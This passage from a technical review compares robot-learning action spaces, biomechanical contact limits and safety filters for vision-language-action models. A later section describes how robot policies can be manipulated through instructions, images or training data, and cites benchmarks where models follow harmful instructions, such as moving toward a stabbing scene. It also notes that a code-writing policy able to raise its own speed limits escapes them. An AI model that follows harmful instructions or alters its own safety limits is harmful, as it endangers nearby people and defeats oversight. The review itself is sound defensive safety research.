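The 109 N push from the torque example is just within the clamping limit for the abdomen but far above the limit for the face. DGUV says the workplace layout should rule out contact with the head.

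Pressure has separate limits, based on when volunteers began to feel pain. The 50 N push against the wall is well within every force limit in the table. But if a corner with an area of 0.2 cm² applies that force, the pressure is 250 N/cm², which exceeds the limit of 190 to 200 N/cm² for the back of the hand. An application fails if it exceeds either limit, so the shape of the tool matters as much as the controller.

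Engineers check compliance with contact force limits by measuring impacts with a sensor mounted on a spring. The *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022), from the insurers' research institute IFA, helps them adjust the limits to their device's stiffness, since the same impact gives a lower reading on a softer spring. In its worked example, the limit for the back of the hand is 250 N on a 75 N/mm device. IFA also warns that many applications exceed the limits unnecessarily because of incorrect safety parameters.

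DGUV's rules for these measurements normally require robots to have safe monitoring of force or torque, speed and position, so motion limits alone are not enough. Limits count only if they qualify as safety functions, which must meet a standard for reliable control hardware and software. The engineer has to switch off any other limit or assume the worst case. Presumably, a policy's learned softness would not count, and neither would an ordinary trajectory generator.

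DGUV also calls for new measurements when the program changes, and assumes that a few selected contact situations can represent the application. That assumption is realistic for a small library of fixed movements. For a policy that composes new paths, the engineer has to measure at the highest force and speed that the safety functions allow.

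## What experiments show about the choice of action space

Researchers compare action spaces by how quickly a policy learns, how often it succeeds after training, how smoothly the robot moves, and how often it exceeds a limit or hits something. An action space can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and many studies report only one or two. Most studies compare single-step outputs, such as joint angles or speeds, so their results are only indirect evidence about motion primitives.

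### Early comparisons in simulation

*A Comparison of Action Spaces for Learning Manipulation Tasks*, by Varin, Grossman and Kuindersma, measures how fast policies learn. A simulated KUKA arm had to insert a peg into a hole with 2 mm of clearance, hammer in a nail, and push a box standing on its narrow side without tipping it over. The table shows how many million training steps a policy needed to reach the 80 percent mark on each task with two common learning algorithms, PPO and SAC.

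| Task | Algorithm | Hand target, impedance control | Joint target, corrected for inertia | Joint target | Torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammering | PPO | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Peg insertion | PPO | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Pushing | PPO | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Hammering | SAC | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.077 | 0.145 |
| Peg insertion | SAC | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Pushing | SAC | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.90 | Not within 5 |

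Learning was fastest with impedance control of the hand in every comparison. Plain joint targets beat torques in only four of the six, so a feedback controller alone doesn't guarantee faster learning. The rewards depend on where the tool is, so a policy that commands joints also has to learn which joint angles put the tool in a given position.

The simulation made the tasks easier for the torque policies by removing gravity in two of them and compensating for it in software in the third. When the policy had to handle gravity itself, torque control learned none of the tasks. But every policy chose an action only ten times a second, so a torque command stayed the same for 100 milliseconds, while the feedback controllers made a correction every 10 milliseconds. The experiment therefore shows only that torque policies learn badly at this low rate. Varin and colleagues describe safety only qualitatively,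 reporting that the torque policies moved more aggressively, with seemingly uncontrolled collisions.

In *Variable Impedance Control in End-Effector Space* (2019), Martín-Martín, Lee and colleagues also measured energy use and contact force. They trained five policies per action space on a simulated Franka arm. The tasks were to move the hand through four points in the air, open a door to 60 degrees, and wipe a table of unknown height. The policies chose an action 20 times a second. The torque policies learned none of these tasks. The joint velocity policies reached up to 75 percent of the goal on the door task but often ran into joint limits.

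In the wiping task, the best policies chose the hand's stiffness as well as its movement. They pressed with 28 N on average, below the 40 N at which the reward began to penalise force. Policies with other outputs either pressed harder or pressed too lightly to wipe. On a real arm, one of the variable-stiffness policies wiped most of a marked line in eight of ten trials. In one of the two failures, the arm moved abruptly and triggered the safety stop.

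Martín-Martín and colleagues also argue that torque commands are safer in contact because they limit the force, but their experiment can't test this, since the torque policies never learned to wipe.

### Thirteen action spaces on a real arm

Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons in *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning* (2023). They trained over 250 policies in simulation, either to move a Franka arm's hand to a target or to push a wooden box to a target. For each action space and task, they then tested the best three of five policies on a real arm.

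In 12 of the 13 action spaces, the policy sets the position or velocity of either the joints or the hand, as an absolute value, a change from the measured value, or a change from the previous target. In the thirteenth, it sets torque. In the table, "violations" is the percentage of steps in which a policy's command broke a constraint of the robot, such as its limits on acceleration or jerk.

| Policy's output | Reaching: success on real arm | Reaching: violations | Pushing: success on real arm | Pushing: violations |
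|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 6% | 100% | 4% | 100% |
| Change from measured joint position | 86% | 14% | 48% | 98% |
| Change from previous joint target | 69% | 0% | 36% | 3% |
| Joint velocity | 100% | 0% | 90% | 66% |
| Change from previous joint velocity target | 93% | 37% | 96% | 55% |
| Change from previous hand velocity target | 58% | 4% | 74% | 6% |
| Torque | 64% | 22% | Not tested | 89% |

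The policies that were best at pushing commanded motions beyond the arm's limits in more than half of all steps. Policies using the action space with the fewest violations succeeded only about a third of the time. On the real arm, a filter and a rate limiter smoothed all commands except torques to keep the motion within limits, so the violation rates measure the policies' commands rather than the arm's actual motion.

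Absolute joint positions fail because a small change in the policy's output can require a joint to move faster than it can. The output range of −1 to 1 covers a joint's entire range, about 5.8 radians for the first joint. If the output changes by 0.1 between decisions, which are a sixtieth of a second apart, the target moves by 0.29 radians, and the joint would have to turn at 17 rad/s to reach it in time, eight times its speed limit. The policies still succeeded in 87 to 100 percent of attempts in simulation because the simulator didn't enforce the limits.

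Aljalbout and colleagues recommend joint velocity, which transferred best to the real arm and needed the least tuning. They add that it had the fewest violations on average, but their results support this only weakly. In pushing, violations averaged 65 percent across the three joint-velocity variants, compared with 66 percent for hand velocity and 67 percent for joint position. In reaching, hand velocity had fewer violations than joint velocity, 11 percent against 17. The hand-velocity variant in the table, with 74 percent success and 6 percent violations in pushing, may be a better compromise for someone who cares about both success and limits.

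Torque policies learned fastest in the reaching task. But in the pushing task, where the hand had to stay close to a rigid table, every torque policy was too jerky or aggressive to run safely on the real arm. Penalties and faster decisions didn't fix this. The pushing result is the most direct evidence here that raw torque is hazardous in practice, though the torque policies ran without the filter and rate limiter that protected the arm from the other policies.

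When Aljalbout and colleagues also put the rate limiter into the simulation, learning became much worse. They attribute this to the loss of the Markov property, which holds when an action's effect depends only on the current state. A limiter's response also depends on its previous commands, which the policy may not observe. Kiemel and Kröger's policies learned well with limits built in, probably in part because the network receives the commanded acceleration as an input. Designers who train with limits should therefore include the quantities those limits depend on in the policy's observations.

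### Picking and pushing with a camera

The policies in the 2023 study received the positions of the box and the target as numbers, while those of Azimi and colleagues use a camera image. For each of four action spaces, Azimi and colleagues trained ten policies in simulation to pick up a block and ten to push it. They tested one of the best for each task on a real Franka arm, with 12 trials for picking and 10 for pushing. A hand-written picking program served as a comparison. All figures except success rates are medians.

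| Policy's output | Picking: success | Picking: time | Picking: jerk (m/s³) | Pushing: distance | Pushing: collisions | Pushing: jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint velocity | 100% | 3.6 s | 16 | 0.41 m | 8 | 14 |
| Change in joint position | 100% | 2.1 s | 53 | 0.10 m | 0 | 24 |
| Change in hand pose | 42% | 14.8 s | 27 | 0.05 m | 0 | 60 |
| Hand velocity | 0% | 9.0 s | 25 | 0.00 m | 2.5 | 25 |
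| Hand-written program | 100% | 15.9 s | 11 | – | – | – |

All four picked up the block in at least 98 percent of simulated attempts, so the simulated success rates did not predict the failures on the real arm. Azimi and colleagues suspect that the step that converts hand movements into joint angles caused these failures. Small errors in the modelled arm lead to wrong joint targets, and near some postures a small hand movement requires a large, abrupt joint movement. Commanding the hand was a disadvantage here, although it had helped learning in the 2019 simulations.

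Joint velocity was the best action space overall, but in pushing, the joint-velocity policy was both the smoothest and the one that collided the most, mainly by hitting the block's edges forcefully. A monitor that measured only jerk would therefore rank it as the safest. Part of the difference in collisions may come from how much it pushed, since it moved the block four times as far as the next best policy. Azimi and colleagues attribute the gentler contact of the position-based policies to a controller that they had tuned to be soft.

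The tests on the real arm are small. Twelve successes in twelve trials are compatible with a true success rate of 78 percent, and the tests used only one trained policy for each action space. The study also has no torque results. Azimi and colleagues tried torque control but found it harder to train and unstable in simulation.

### Choosing among named skills

Policies that choose named skills come closer to full motion primitives. *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Behavior Primitives for Diverse Manipulation Tasks* (Nasiriany, Liu and Zhu, 2021) presents one such method, MAPLE, and *Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning via Parameterized Action Primitives* (Dalal, Pathak and Salakhutdinov, 2021) presents another, RAPS.

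| System | Skill | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| MAPLE | Reach | Target point |
| MAPLE | Grasp | Target point and hand angle |
| MAPLE | Push | Starting point, hand angle and displacement |
| MAPLE | Release | None |
| MAPLE | Single step | One small hand movement, optionally with the gripper |
| RAPS | Grasp, release | How far to close or open the gripper |
| RAPS | Lift, drop, push, pull, shift left, shift right | Distance |
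| RAPS | Move by a displacement | Three distances |
| RAPS | Twist about either of two axes | Angle |
| RAPS | Three combined reach-and-grasp skills | Two to four numbers for position, angle and gripper |

In MAPLE, one network picks the skill, a second sets its arguments, and a hand-written controller carries it out. For example, to reach for something on a table, the hand rises to a set height, moves across, and comes down. Over eight simulated tasks, with five training runs each, MAPLE succeeded 90 percent of the time on average. A policy limited to single steps averaged 19 percent and usually got stuck after the first stage of a task.

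The action space doesn't explain all of this gain. The policies with skills also received an extra reward for aiming those skills near relevant objects, such as a block to grasp. When Nasiriany and colleagues removed this reward, MAPLE could no longer solve the one task on which they tested the change. The comparison policy also didn't output raw torques, since a controller for the hand carried out each of its single-step actions.

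RAPS learns from camera images and gets a reward only when the task is complete. In a set of 50 simulated tasks, it solved or made progress on 43, compared with 21 for a policy that outputs small hand movements. With each of three learning algorithms, it learned to open a hinged cabinet in every evaluation, while the policies without skills never opened it. RAPS did worse at flicking a light switch when trained with SAC, succeeding in 67 percent of attempts, compared with 86 percent for the policy without skills.

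RAPS learns much faster when training is measured in hours, because the network processes far fewer images, but its advantage is smaller when training is measured in low-level commands. Dalal and colleagues also timed untrained policies on a real arm, where an episode took 0.51 seconds with RAPS and 16.49 seconds without it. The RAPS episode contained only five skills of about a tenth of a second each, so the difference probably reflects computing delays more than how quickly a robot would finish a task.

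Neither MAPLE nor RAPS reports collisions, contact forces or violations of motion limits among its results. MAPLE's wiping task penalises pressing too hard, and two RAPS tasks confine the hand to a region around the object, but Dalal and colleagues added that boundary to help exploration. On a real arm, MAPLE succeeded in 93 percent of trials at stacking boxes and 83 percent at tidying a table, with 30 trials of each. Most failures came from repeated bad grasps or from the arm reaching a joint limit, which triggered a safety halt. The skills could therefore still move the arm to its joint limits, where a separate safeguard had to stop it.

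### Where direct commands do well

For walking robots, several results favour torque, two of which Azimi and colleagues summarise. Chen and colleagues found that torque policies for a four-legged robot outperformed position-based ones across a range of controller gains. Kim and colleagues found that torque policies for a two-legged robot transferred better from simulation to reality. In both studies, however, the position-based policies needed less training data. Kim and colleagues reduced the extra training their torque policies needed by first training with gravity compensation.

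In an earlier comparison, Peng and van de Panne found that policies whose outputs had built-in feedback learned faster and were more robust than policies that output torques. They tested only simulated two-dimensional figures, while the later work included real robots, so the later results are stronger evidence about hardware.

A walking robot's foot often hits the ground slightly earlier or later than planned, and a leg that yields can absorb the error. An arm inserting a peg, however, has to hold a precise position. This difference may explain why torque does better in walking than in manipulation, but none of these studies tests both kinds of robot under the same conditions.

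Some racing drones use neural networks that command the motors directly. In April 2025, one from Delft University of Technology won a race between autonomous drones in Abu Dhabi and beat human champions. A drone has only four motors to coordinate, touches nothing in normal flight, and gains from every millisecond it saves. The win shows that direct motor commands can work at the highest level of drone racing, but not that they caused the win, because the teams' drones also differ in vision and training. A race also measures speed rather than safety.

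### What abstraction costs

One drawback of motion primitives is slower reaction. The policy can't stop a RAPS skill early or respond if the object slips while the skill is running, and the longest skill runs for 1,500 low-level commands. A lower-level safety program can still interrupt the skill, as Thumm and Althoff's shield does with a planned path, so the delay harms performance more than safety. Ace got its best results at a middling decision rate, which suggests that slower decisions can even help learning.

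Another limitation is that a library can't contain every useful movement. MAPLE failed every attempt at inserting a peg when it had only skills, but succeeded every time when it could also use single-step actions. It used skills to pick up the peg and line it up with the hole, then pushed it in with single steps. RAPS likewise couldn't open the hinged cabinet without its general-purpose move. Even with that move, it can only approximate a smooth circle with a long series of short straight segments, because each move has a fixed target.

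Fallbacks to small movements weaken the safety argument for a finite library, because engineers can't test every combination of these movements. In MAPLE, the policy used them during insertion, when the arm was in contact and the forces mattered most. *Impedance Primitive-augmented Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks* (2025) addresses part of the problem by adding skills with adjustable stiffness to MAPLE.

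The controller beneath the policy also needs tuning. Azimi and colleagues report that badly chosen gains made the real arm vibrate, move unstably or shut down, and they had to reduce the stiffness. In the door task of Martín-Martín and colleagues, a soft setting couldn't overcome the door's friction, while a stiff one opened it with more force than necessary. To make their comparison fair, Aljalbout and colleagues trained more than 20,000 policies in simulation and tested over 1,500 on the real arm before the final runs. A torque policy has no controller gains to tune, but Aljalbout and colleagues found no other tuning that made it safe for pushing.

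### One label, several treatments

"Joint position" can describe systems that behave very differently. Sangwan and Zhang (2026), in *Same Label, Different Interface*, trace what happens between a policy's output and the motor of a simulated Franka arm:

1. Software clips the output to the range from −1 to 1.
2. A filter adds 20 percent of the new output to 80 percent of the previous filtered value.
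3. Software multiplies the result by a physical scale, in radians.
4. It adds this to the joint's current angle and holds the sum as the reference until the next decision, a fifteenth of a second later.
5. A feedback law computes a torque from the reference and the measured state, 120 times a second.
6. Software cuts off any torque above the joint's limit.

The feedback law is the usual spring and damper, with the reference

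$$q_{\mathrm{ref}} = q_0 + S\,\bar a ,$$

where $q_0$ is the angle at the time of the decision, $\bar a$ the filtered output and $S$ the scale. The label "joint position" reveals little about $S$, the filter, the gains or the torque limit.

Sangwan and Zhang trained ten policies for each of five versions of this chain on three assembly tasks: inserting a peg, meshing gears and threading a nut. Two of the versions differed only in scale, and both could be called position control. The calibrated version used a scale of about 0.035 radians per decision. The other set each joint's scale to the distance from its normal position to the farther end of its range, which was 67 to 105 times as large.

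| Task | Median success lost with the large scale | Median success lost without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gear meshing | 0.980 | 0.238 |
| Nut threading | 0.645 | 0.199 |

A difference of 1.000 means that the median success rate fell from 100% to 0%. With the large scale, each of the 30 policies succeeded in fewer than half of its attempts. The effect of the filter was less consistent, and its uncertainty range for nut threading includes zero.

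The large scale probably fails because the policy, although it outputs positions, mostly switches the torque between its extremes. The stiffness is 80 N m per radian, so at the calibrated scale a full output initially adds at most 2.8 N m. At the large scale, the same output commands about 232 N m at the first joint, far above its 87 N m limit, so any filtered output above 0.38 produces the maximum torque. In the wrist joints, which have a limit of 12 N m, this happens above 0.05.

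The large scale was chosen as an extreme example. In a smaller check on peg insertion, all six policies trained at half or twice the calibrated scale succeeded in at least half their attempts. Ordinary differences between laboratories may therefore matter much less than the headline figures suggest.

Sangwan and Zhang also tried to compare position and velocity control fairly. They chose the velocity scale $S_V$ so that the same filtered output adds the same torque under both laws:

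$$K_p\,S = \frac{K_v\,S_V}{\Delta t},$$

where $K_p$ is the stiffness, $K_v$ the velocity gain and $\Delta t$ the time between decisions. This helped velocity control in gear meshing and nut threading. Position control still had a higher median success rate on all three tasks, by 1.000 for the peg, 0.305 for the gears and 0.227 for the nut, although the last difference is uncertain.

But matching the torque lowers the highest speed the velocity policy can request at the first four joints from 0.52 rad/s to 0.07 rad/s, so some of the remaining gap may come from the arm moving slowly. Two control laws that respond differently to the robot's motion can't match in every respect, so a fair comparison requires specifying which quantity is held equal.

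### Reading the earlier results again

The same problem affects the earlier comparisons. Aljalbout and colleagues' three versions of joint-position control had success rates of 4 to 48 percent in real pushing, and violation rates of 3 to 100 percent. These versions differ from one another more than many differently labeled action spaces do.

Azimi and colleagues used different action scales in simulation and on the real arm. In simulation, a full-scale output commanded 1 rad/s under velocity control (assuming the unit is radians per second) and 0.05 radians per 40 milliseconds, or 1.25 rad/s, under position control. In the real picking task, it commanded 0.2 rad/s under velocity control and 1.5 rad/s under position control. The velocity policy worked with far smaller commands there, which could explain part of its lower jerk and its slower picking. The position-controlled joints would have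 lagged behind their targets, so the actual speeds differed less than the commanded ones.

Martín-Martín and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their energy results, because the joint-based policies could move farther per step than the hand-based ones. Despite these problems, the comparisons show across several laboratories and tasks that torque control is hard to learn for arms at 10 to 60 decisions a second. The advantage of joint velocity over joint position is less certain, since Sangwan and Zhang found the reverse in simulated assembly.

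Sangwan and Zhang suggest that every study report the whole chain, including scales, filters, gains, decision rates and torque limits. This would also help a safety engineer, because each item affects how far, fast or hard the robot moves for a given output. But their own experiment, run in simulation, measures only success after a fixed amount of training.

### Few direct measurements of safety

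When these studies measure something close to safety, they use different measures. Martín-Martín and colleagues report contact force, Aljalbout and colleagues count commands that break limits, and Azimi and colleagues count collisions, so the results can't be combined into a single ranking of action spaces. Even within Azimi and colleagues' study, joint velocity had the fewest collisions with the floor in simulation by the end of training but the most collisions in real-world pushing.

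Success rates don't measure safety, because a robot can complete a task while hitting things along the way. Kiemel and Kröger count violations when they compare safe ranges with penalties, but both of their policies command motion rather than torques. None of these studies directly tests a torque policy against a primitive-based one. Such a test would require training each policy at the decision rate that suits it, putting equally strict safeguards beneath both, and recording contact forces and limit violations on a real arm.

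## When the policy is mistaken or manipulated

The experiments on action spaces mostly test policies in situations like those they were trained for. An unfamiliar scene, a training fault or deliberate interference can make a policy output almost anything. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists the training data, the instruction, the camera image and the robot's joint readings as points where someone could interfere. A safety argument that covers all these cases can't rely on the policy, so it has to rely on limits that hold for every output.

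Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) show in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* that if fixed checks decide which movements may run, every movement the robot runs satisfies those checks, whatever the network's weights are. The one-line proof is that no other movement can reach the motors. They add that this doesn't guarantee that the robot completes its task or avoids hazards that the checks don't model.

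A limit on the movements a robot can make is more useful than a low failure rate in a test. Tests measure how often a policy fails when it mostly acts sensibly, but someone who manipulates the policy may get it to choose the worst permitted movement every time.

### One knife, three kinds of harm

A kitchen robot asked to pass a knife can cause harm by moving too fast or too abruptly, by hitting something, or by carrying out the wrong action, even if the motion is smooth.

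| Kind of harm | Example | What a check needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | The arm swings the knife round at full speed | The position, speed and acceleration of each joint |
| Spatial | The blade hits the person's forearm on the way | Also the shape and place of the arm, the knife and the person |
| Of purpose | The robot hands the knife to a toddler | Also what the person wants and what would follow |

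Kinematic limits prevent the first of these whatever the policy outputs, and enforcing them requires only the joint sensors. But the engineer has to choose limits that suit what the robot is holding. A knife tip with an area of 1 mm² reaches the pressure limit for the back of a person's hand, 200 N/cm², at a force of 2 N, about the weight of an apple. By the formula for peak force, a 4 kg mass produces 2 N at about 4 mm/s. This speed is a rough estimate because the formula describes blunt contact, but no useful speed limit would make the tip safe to touch.

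A collision check can also work whatever the policy outputs, provided it includes the blade, which reaches well beyond the robot's hand. Handing the knife to a person complicates the check, because the robot has to bring the knife to the person's hand. The software must exempt that hand from the check, at least near the handle. If the exemption covers the whole knife, the check will also allow the blade to touch the person's hand.

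Handing a knife to a toddler can pass every check on speed, torque and distance. A restricted set of skills helps a little. If the only routine for passing a knife turns the handle toward the receiver, the policy can't offer the blade first, but it can still pick the wrong receiver.

The benchmark *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) sorts hazards into 13 categories in three families: physical interaction, instructions and vision. The instruction and vision families describe where an error starts, so a misleading instruction could lead to any of the three kinds of harm in the table.

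### What current models send to the controller

Many vision-language-action models output small movements of the robot's hand. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang et al., 2026) describes this interface for π0.5, a widely used model from the company Physical Intelligence. Each action contains six numbers that specify a small change in the hand's position and orientation, plus a gripper command. The robot runs eight actions at 20 hertz, for 0.4 seconds of motion, before it queries the model again. A conventional controller converts the hand movements into joint motion.

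The maximum size of an action sets a crude speed limit. In the simulations in *Beyond Behaviour* (Vo and Phung, 2026), a full-scale command moves the hand's target 5 cm per step, which at 20 hertz is 1 m/s along each axis. This doesn't limit acceleration, because the next command can point the other way. It also doesn't limit joint speed, which depends on the arm's posture as well.

Park and colleagues' filter passes the gripper command on unchanged. If the policy opens the gripper with the knife 1 m above someone's foot, the knife lands at 4.4 m/s, even though the arm hasn't moved.

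### What the 2026 benchmarks find

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety measurements to two existing simulated benchmarks and tested 24 policies on them. Its eight rules include limits on contact force (200 N), joint torque (87 N m), the tilt of a carried object (15 degrees) and the displacement of a bystander object (5 mm). On the tabletop tasks of LIBERO, the fifteen policies with success rates above 90 percent broke a rule in 18 to 28 percent of episodes. On the kitchen tasks of RoboCasa-365, policies broke a rule in 38 to 56 percent of their successful episodes.

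More successful policies were not necessarily safer. Among five policies tested in the same kitchen scenes, success rates ranged from 43 to 82 percent, while the share of episodes without a violation stayed between 49 and 52 percent.

These percentages don't directly measure danger. Moving a salt shaker by 6 mm counts as a violation, and the scenes contain no people. On one kitchen task, every successful run of every policy broke a rule, so the task or the rule may be at fault. The timing of the violations is more informative, because in a typical LIBERO episode with excessive force, the force stayed above the limit for a single control step. A monitor running at the policy's rate would react too late, so the layer below the policy has to limit the force in advance.

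Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, built simulated scenes around hazards and trained eight vision-language-action models on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. In one group of tasks, the arm had to avoid a human hand holding an unfamiliar object. The best model, π0.5, succeeded in 51.3 percent of attempts and collided in 10.0 percent, so most of its failures involved no collision. A conventional planner with exact knowledge of the scene succeeded in 87 percent and never collided. Increasing the number of demonstrations tenfold lowered π0.5's collision rate only from 12.7 to 10.0 percent.

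In some of the failures without a collision, the models made a stable, smooth grasp of the wrong object, especially when several objects looked alike.

Cui and colleagues also asked two models that reason about robot tasks to judge dangerous instructions from a picture. RoboBrain 2.0 refused 80 percent of the openly malicious instructions, 40 percent of those that required predicting a physical hazard, and 20 percent of those with a subtle trap. RynnBrain refused 56, 72 and 36 percent, respectively. This measure counts only dangerous instructions, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

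Models that output movements often have no way to refuse except to stay still. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) gives such policies harmful instructions and counts a response as unsafe if any predicted movement exceeds a threshold. At the strictest threshold, ten model families gave unsafe responses every time. This shows that the models don't refuse, but the test doesn't distinguish a harmless drift of the hand from a stab.

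Vo and Phung examined which direction three models would move in when shown frames from videos of a robot causing visible harm, such as starting a fire or stabbing a person. The instruction was "complete the household task". On one set of videos, the first predicted movement was mostly toward the danger for all three models, and on a second set for two of them. Vo and Phung did not compare these movements with those in calm scenes, so the danger may have made no difference. The models may have just continued the task, which is still worrying when the task is harmful.

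### What a safety filter changes

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) puts a filter between π0.5 and the arm. The filter treats each action chunk as a desired path and corrects the joint velocities 150 times a second to keep the arm, and anything it holds, away from obstacles. The paper compares it in simulation with VLSA, an earlier filter that protects only the hand.

| Filter | Task success | Episodes with a collision | Success without a collision |
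|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 76.9% | 18.3% |
| VLSA | 68.1% | 27.0% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA, ignoring the held object | 52.2% | 23.3% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 55.5% | 8.8% | 52.1% |

Ignoring the held object almost tripled the collisions, which is a strong reason to model the knife. The full filter prevented the most collisions, but it was not clearly better than VLSA at completing tasks safely.

In one of the four groups of tasks, the full filter lowered the success rate from 49.5 to 39.0 percent. Some failures occurred because the filter kept the policy from touching an object it was trying to pick up. That could be an advantage when the object is a knife. On the real arm, the software exempts only the objects named in the task from the collision check, so if someone asks for a spoon and the policy reaches for a knife, the filter should keep the hand away from the knife. A spatial check can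 therefore catch some cases where the policy pursues the wrong goal, provided the check gets the target from a source other than the policy. But if a harmful instruction names the knife, the filter exempts it.

Park and colleagues' filter instead reads the target from the policy's attention, the internal weights that determine which parts of the image most affect its output. If the policy mistakenly targets the knife, the filter exempts the knife from collision avoidance. Reading the target this way takes less than a millisecond, and the estimate changes with the task. With moving obstacles, the policy collided in 76 percent of episodes without a filter, averaged over four groups of tasks. A filter that located the obstacle only at the start, and so relied on an out-of-date position, reduced this only to 71 percent, while Park and colleagues' filter reduced it to 27 percent.

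Safety checks can prevent collisions without helping the robot finish more tasks. In simulations by Zhong and colleagues, fixed checks cut collisions from 18 to 4 percent of episodes, but success barely changed (from 54 to 55 percent) and the robot got stuck more often (from 12 to 17 percent). When a learned model also ranked the permitted movements, success rose to 62 percent and the robot got stuck in only 9 percent of episodes. The model ranks only movements that pass the checks, so it doesn't weaken them.

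In *VLA-Stem*, Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of VLSA that also covers parts of the arm. When the arm had to pick up a cube among fixed obstacles, the filter lowered the collision rate from 88 to 23 percent, but only 15 percent of attempts succeeded, compared with 72 percent when there were no obstacles. The filter's small corrections near the cube spoiled the grasp. In scenes with moving obstacles, the collision rate was low partly because some attempts failed before the arm reached the obstacle, so the rate means little without the success rate.

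A general reason for such failures, according to *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), is that corrections can take the robot into situations that the demonstrations didn't cover. The paper proposes more varied demonstrations as a remedy. Corrections can also make success more likely. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and colleagues (2026) tested five agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings, where collisions block movement. A simple guard removed 62 to 98 percent of the collision steps and raised success by 7 to 29 percentage points. They also found that a safe movement close to the policy's preferred one is rarely available, which is a problem for filters that search for the nearest permitted action.

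Some filters are themselves learned, which lets a user state a constraint in words. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports that such filters reduce collisions, but with camera images as input, collision rates on two tasks were still 46 to 72 percent. These filters are useful when nobody can write the constraint as a formula, but they are unsuitable as the final safeguard.

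### When the low-level controller is also a network

In Figure's humanoid system Helix 02, a learned network tracks the policy's joint targets 1,000 times a second. Software can still check the targets before this network receives them, but the proof no longer extends from the checked motion to the real one. With a feedback law, an engineer can calculate the tracking error from the stiffness and the load. A large network usually has no such formula, and engineers can only measure how far the robot strays during tests.

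VLA-Stem provides some measurements, though for an arm. Zou and colleagues place a small learned network below a vision-language-action model. The network receives the model's action chunk as a reference path, along with the joint angles and the positions of obstacles, and can move the arm off that path or make it wait. On a real arm, the network reduced collision rates from 73–100 percent to 20–40 percent, with 15 trials per setting.

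In another test, the reference path was bent by 15 to 20 cm, and the arm stayed closer to the bent path than to the original in 88 of 90 runs. A lower network that follows its reference path this reliably will also follow one that someone has tampered with. Yet the arm's distance from the bent path averaged 23 percent of the original path's length. For a 30 cm movement, that would be about 7 cm, so checking only the reference path for collisions would be a poor guide to where the arm goes.

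The engineer can restore part of the guarantee by bounding the lower layer separately. A cap on the network's torque output limits how hard the robot can push steadily, but not how fast it can move. A conventional program can also compare the measured motion with the checked path and take over when they diverge. Suppose it intervenes when the hand is 5 cm off the path and moving away at 1 m/s, and can then brake at 10 m/s². The hand travels another 5 cm before it stops, so the collision check needs a margin of at least 10 cm, plus the distance the hand travels during the reaction time. The guarantee then doesn't depend on the lower network behaving predictably, provided the conventional program can stop the robot without it. That may not be possible on a humanoid, if the network that tracks the joint targets also keeps the robot upright.

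### What an outside guarantee has to assume

A guarantee that doesn't depend on the policy holds only if the policy can't change the controller or its limits. This is easy to ensure when a network only returns a list of numbers, but harder when the policy writes programs, as in Code as Policies, and they run on a computer that also stores the robot's settings. If such a program can raise the speed limit, the limit no longer constrains the policy. The limits should be in a separate controller that accepts movements from the policy's computer but no changes to its settings. Zhong and colleagues run their checks on the robot itself, where they take 14 milliseconds, and use a remote computer only to rank movements, so the checks continue if the connection fails.

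The second assumption is that the sensors are reliable. Speed limits need only the joint sensors, but collision checks need sensors that detect everything the robot could hit. Zhong and colleagues say their guarantee does not cover transparent obstacles or blind spots. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute some of their remaining collisions to obstacles the sensors never observed and to objects that slipped in the gripper. If the filter uses the same camera as the policy, one misleading image can make both fail, so separate sensors are worth their cost.

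Third, the controller's software must implement the derivation correctly, finish in time and use an accurate model of the robot. If nobody enters a heavy payload into that model, the arm needs more distance to stop than the controller calculates. The controller may also have no permitted command left, because, as Wilkinson and colleagues note, a fast obstacle can require the arm to move away faster than it can.

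The fourth assumption, that stopping is safe, fails in the knife example. Even with Thumm and Althoff's shield, a person could walk into a stationary blade. A better fallback would turn the blade away or lower it to the table before stopping.

### Robots that can't simply stop

Zhong and colleagues require engineers to verify a new stopping manoeuvre for every type of robot. For legged robots, their checks also cover balance, slope and step height. They tested the system only on simulated tabletop tasks, so the part for legged robots is still a proposal.

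A walking robot can't stop by freezing its joints. Suppose a humanoid walks at 1 m/s with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the ground. In a common simplified model, which treats the body as a point mass at constant height, the robot comes to rest over its foot only if it places the foot

$$v\sqrt{\frac{h}{g}} = 1\cdot\sqrt{\frac{0.9}{9.81}} \approx 0.30\ \text{m}$$

ahead of the centre of mass, where $v$ is its speed, $h$ the height and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. If the foot is further back, the robot has to take another step, which requires a free patch of ground and a working balance controller.

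If the joints lock instead, the robot topples. When a 1.6 m humanoid falls like a rigid rod, a hand that started 1 m above the ground hits it at about 4.3 m/s. A knife in that hand would be moving faster than most arms would be allowed to swing it, even though every joint is at rest and within its limits. The fallback trajectory therefore has to include the steps that bring the robot to a stable stance, and software has to check them before each new movement. If a learned network carries out those steps, the fallback depends on the component it was supposed to guard against.

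A multirotor drone can stop in the air, but only with its motors running. Flying at 10 m/s and braking at 5 m/s², it needs 10 m of clear space to stop. If a safety system cuts the power at a height of 10 m, the drone hits the ground 1.4 seconds later at 14 m/s, so cutting the power, an emergency stop that suits a robot arm, is the worst response here.

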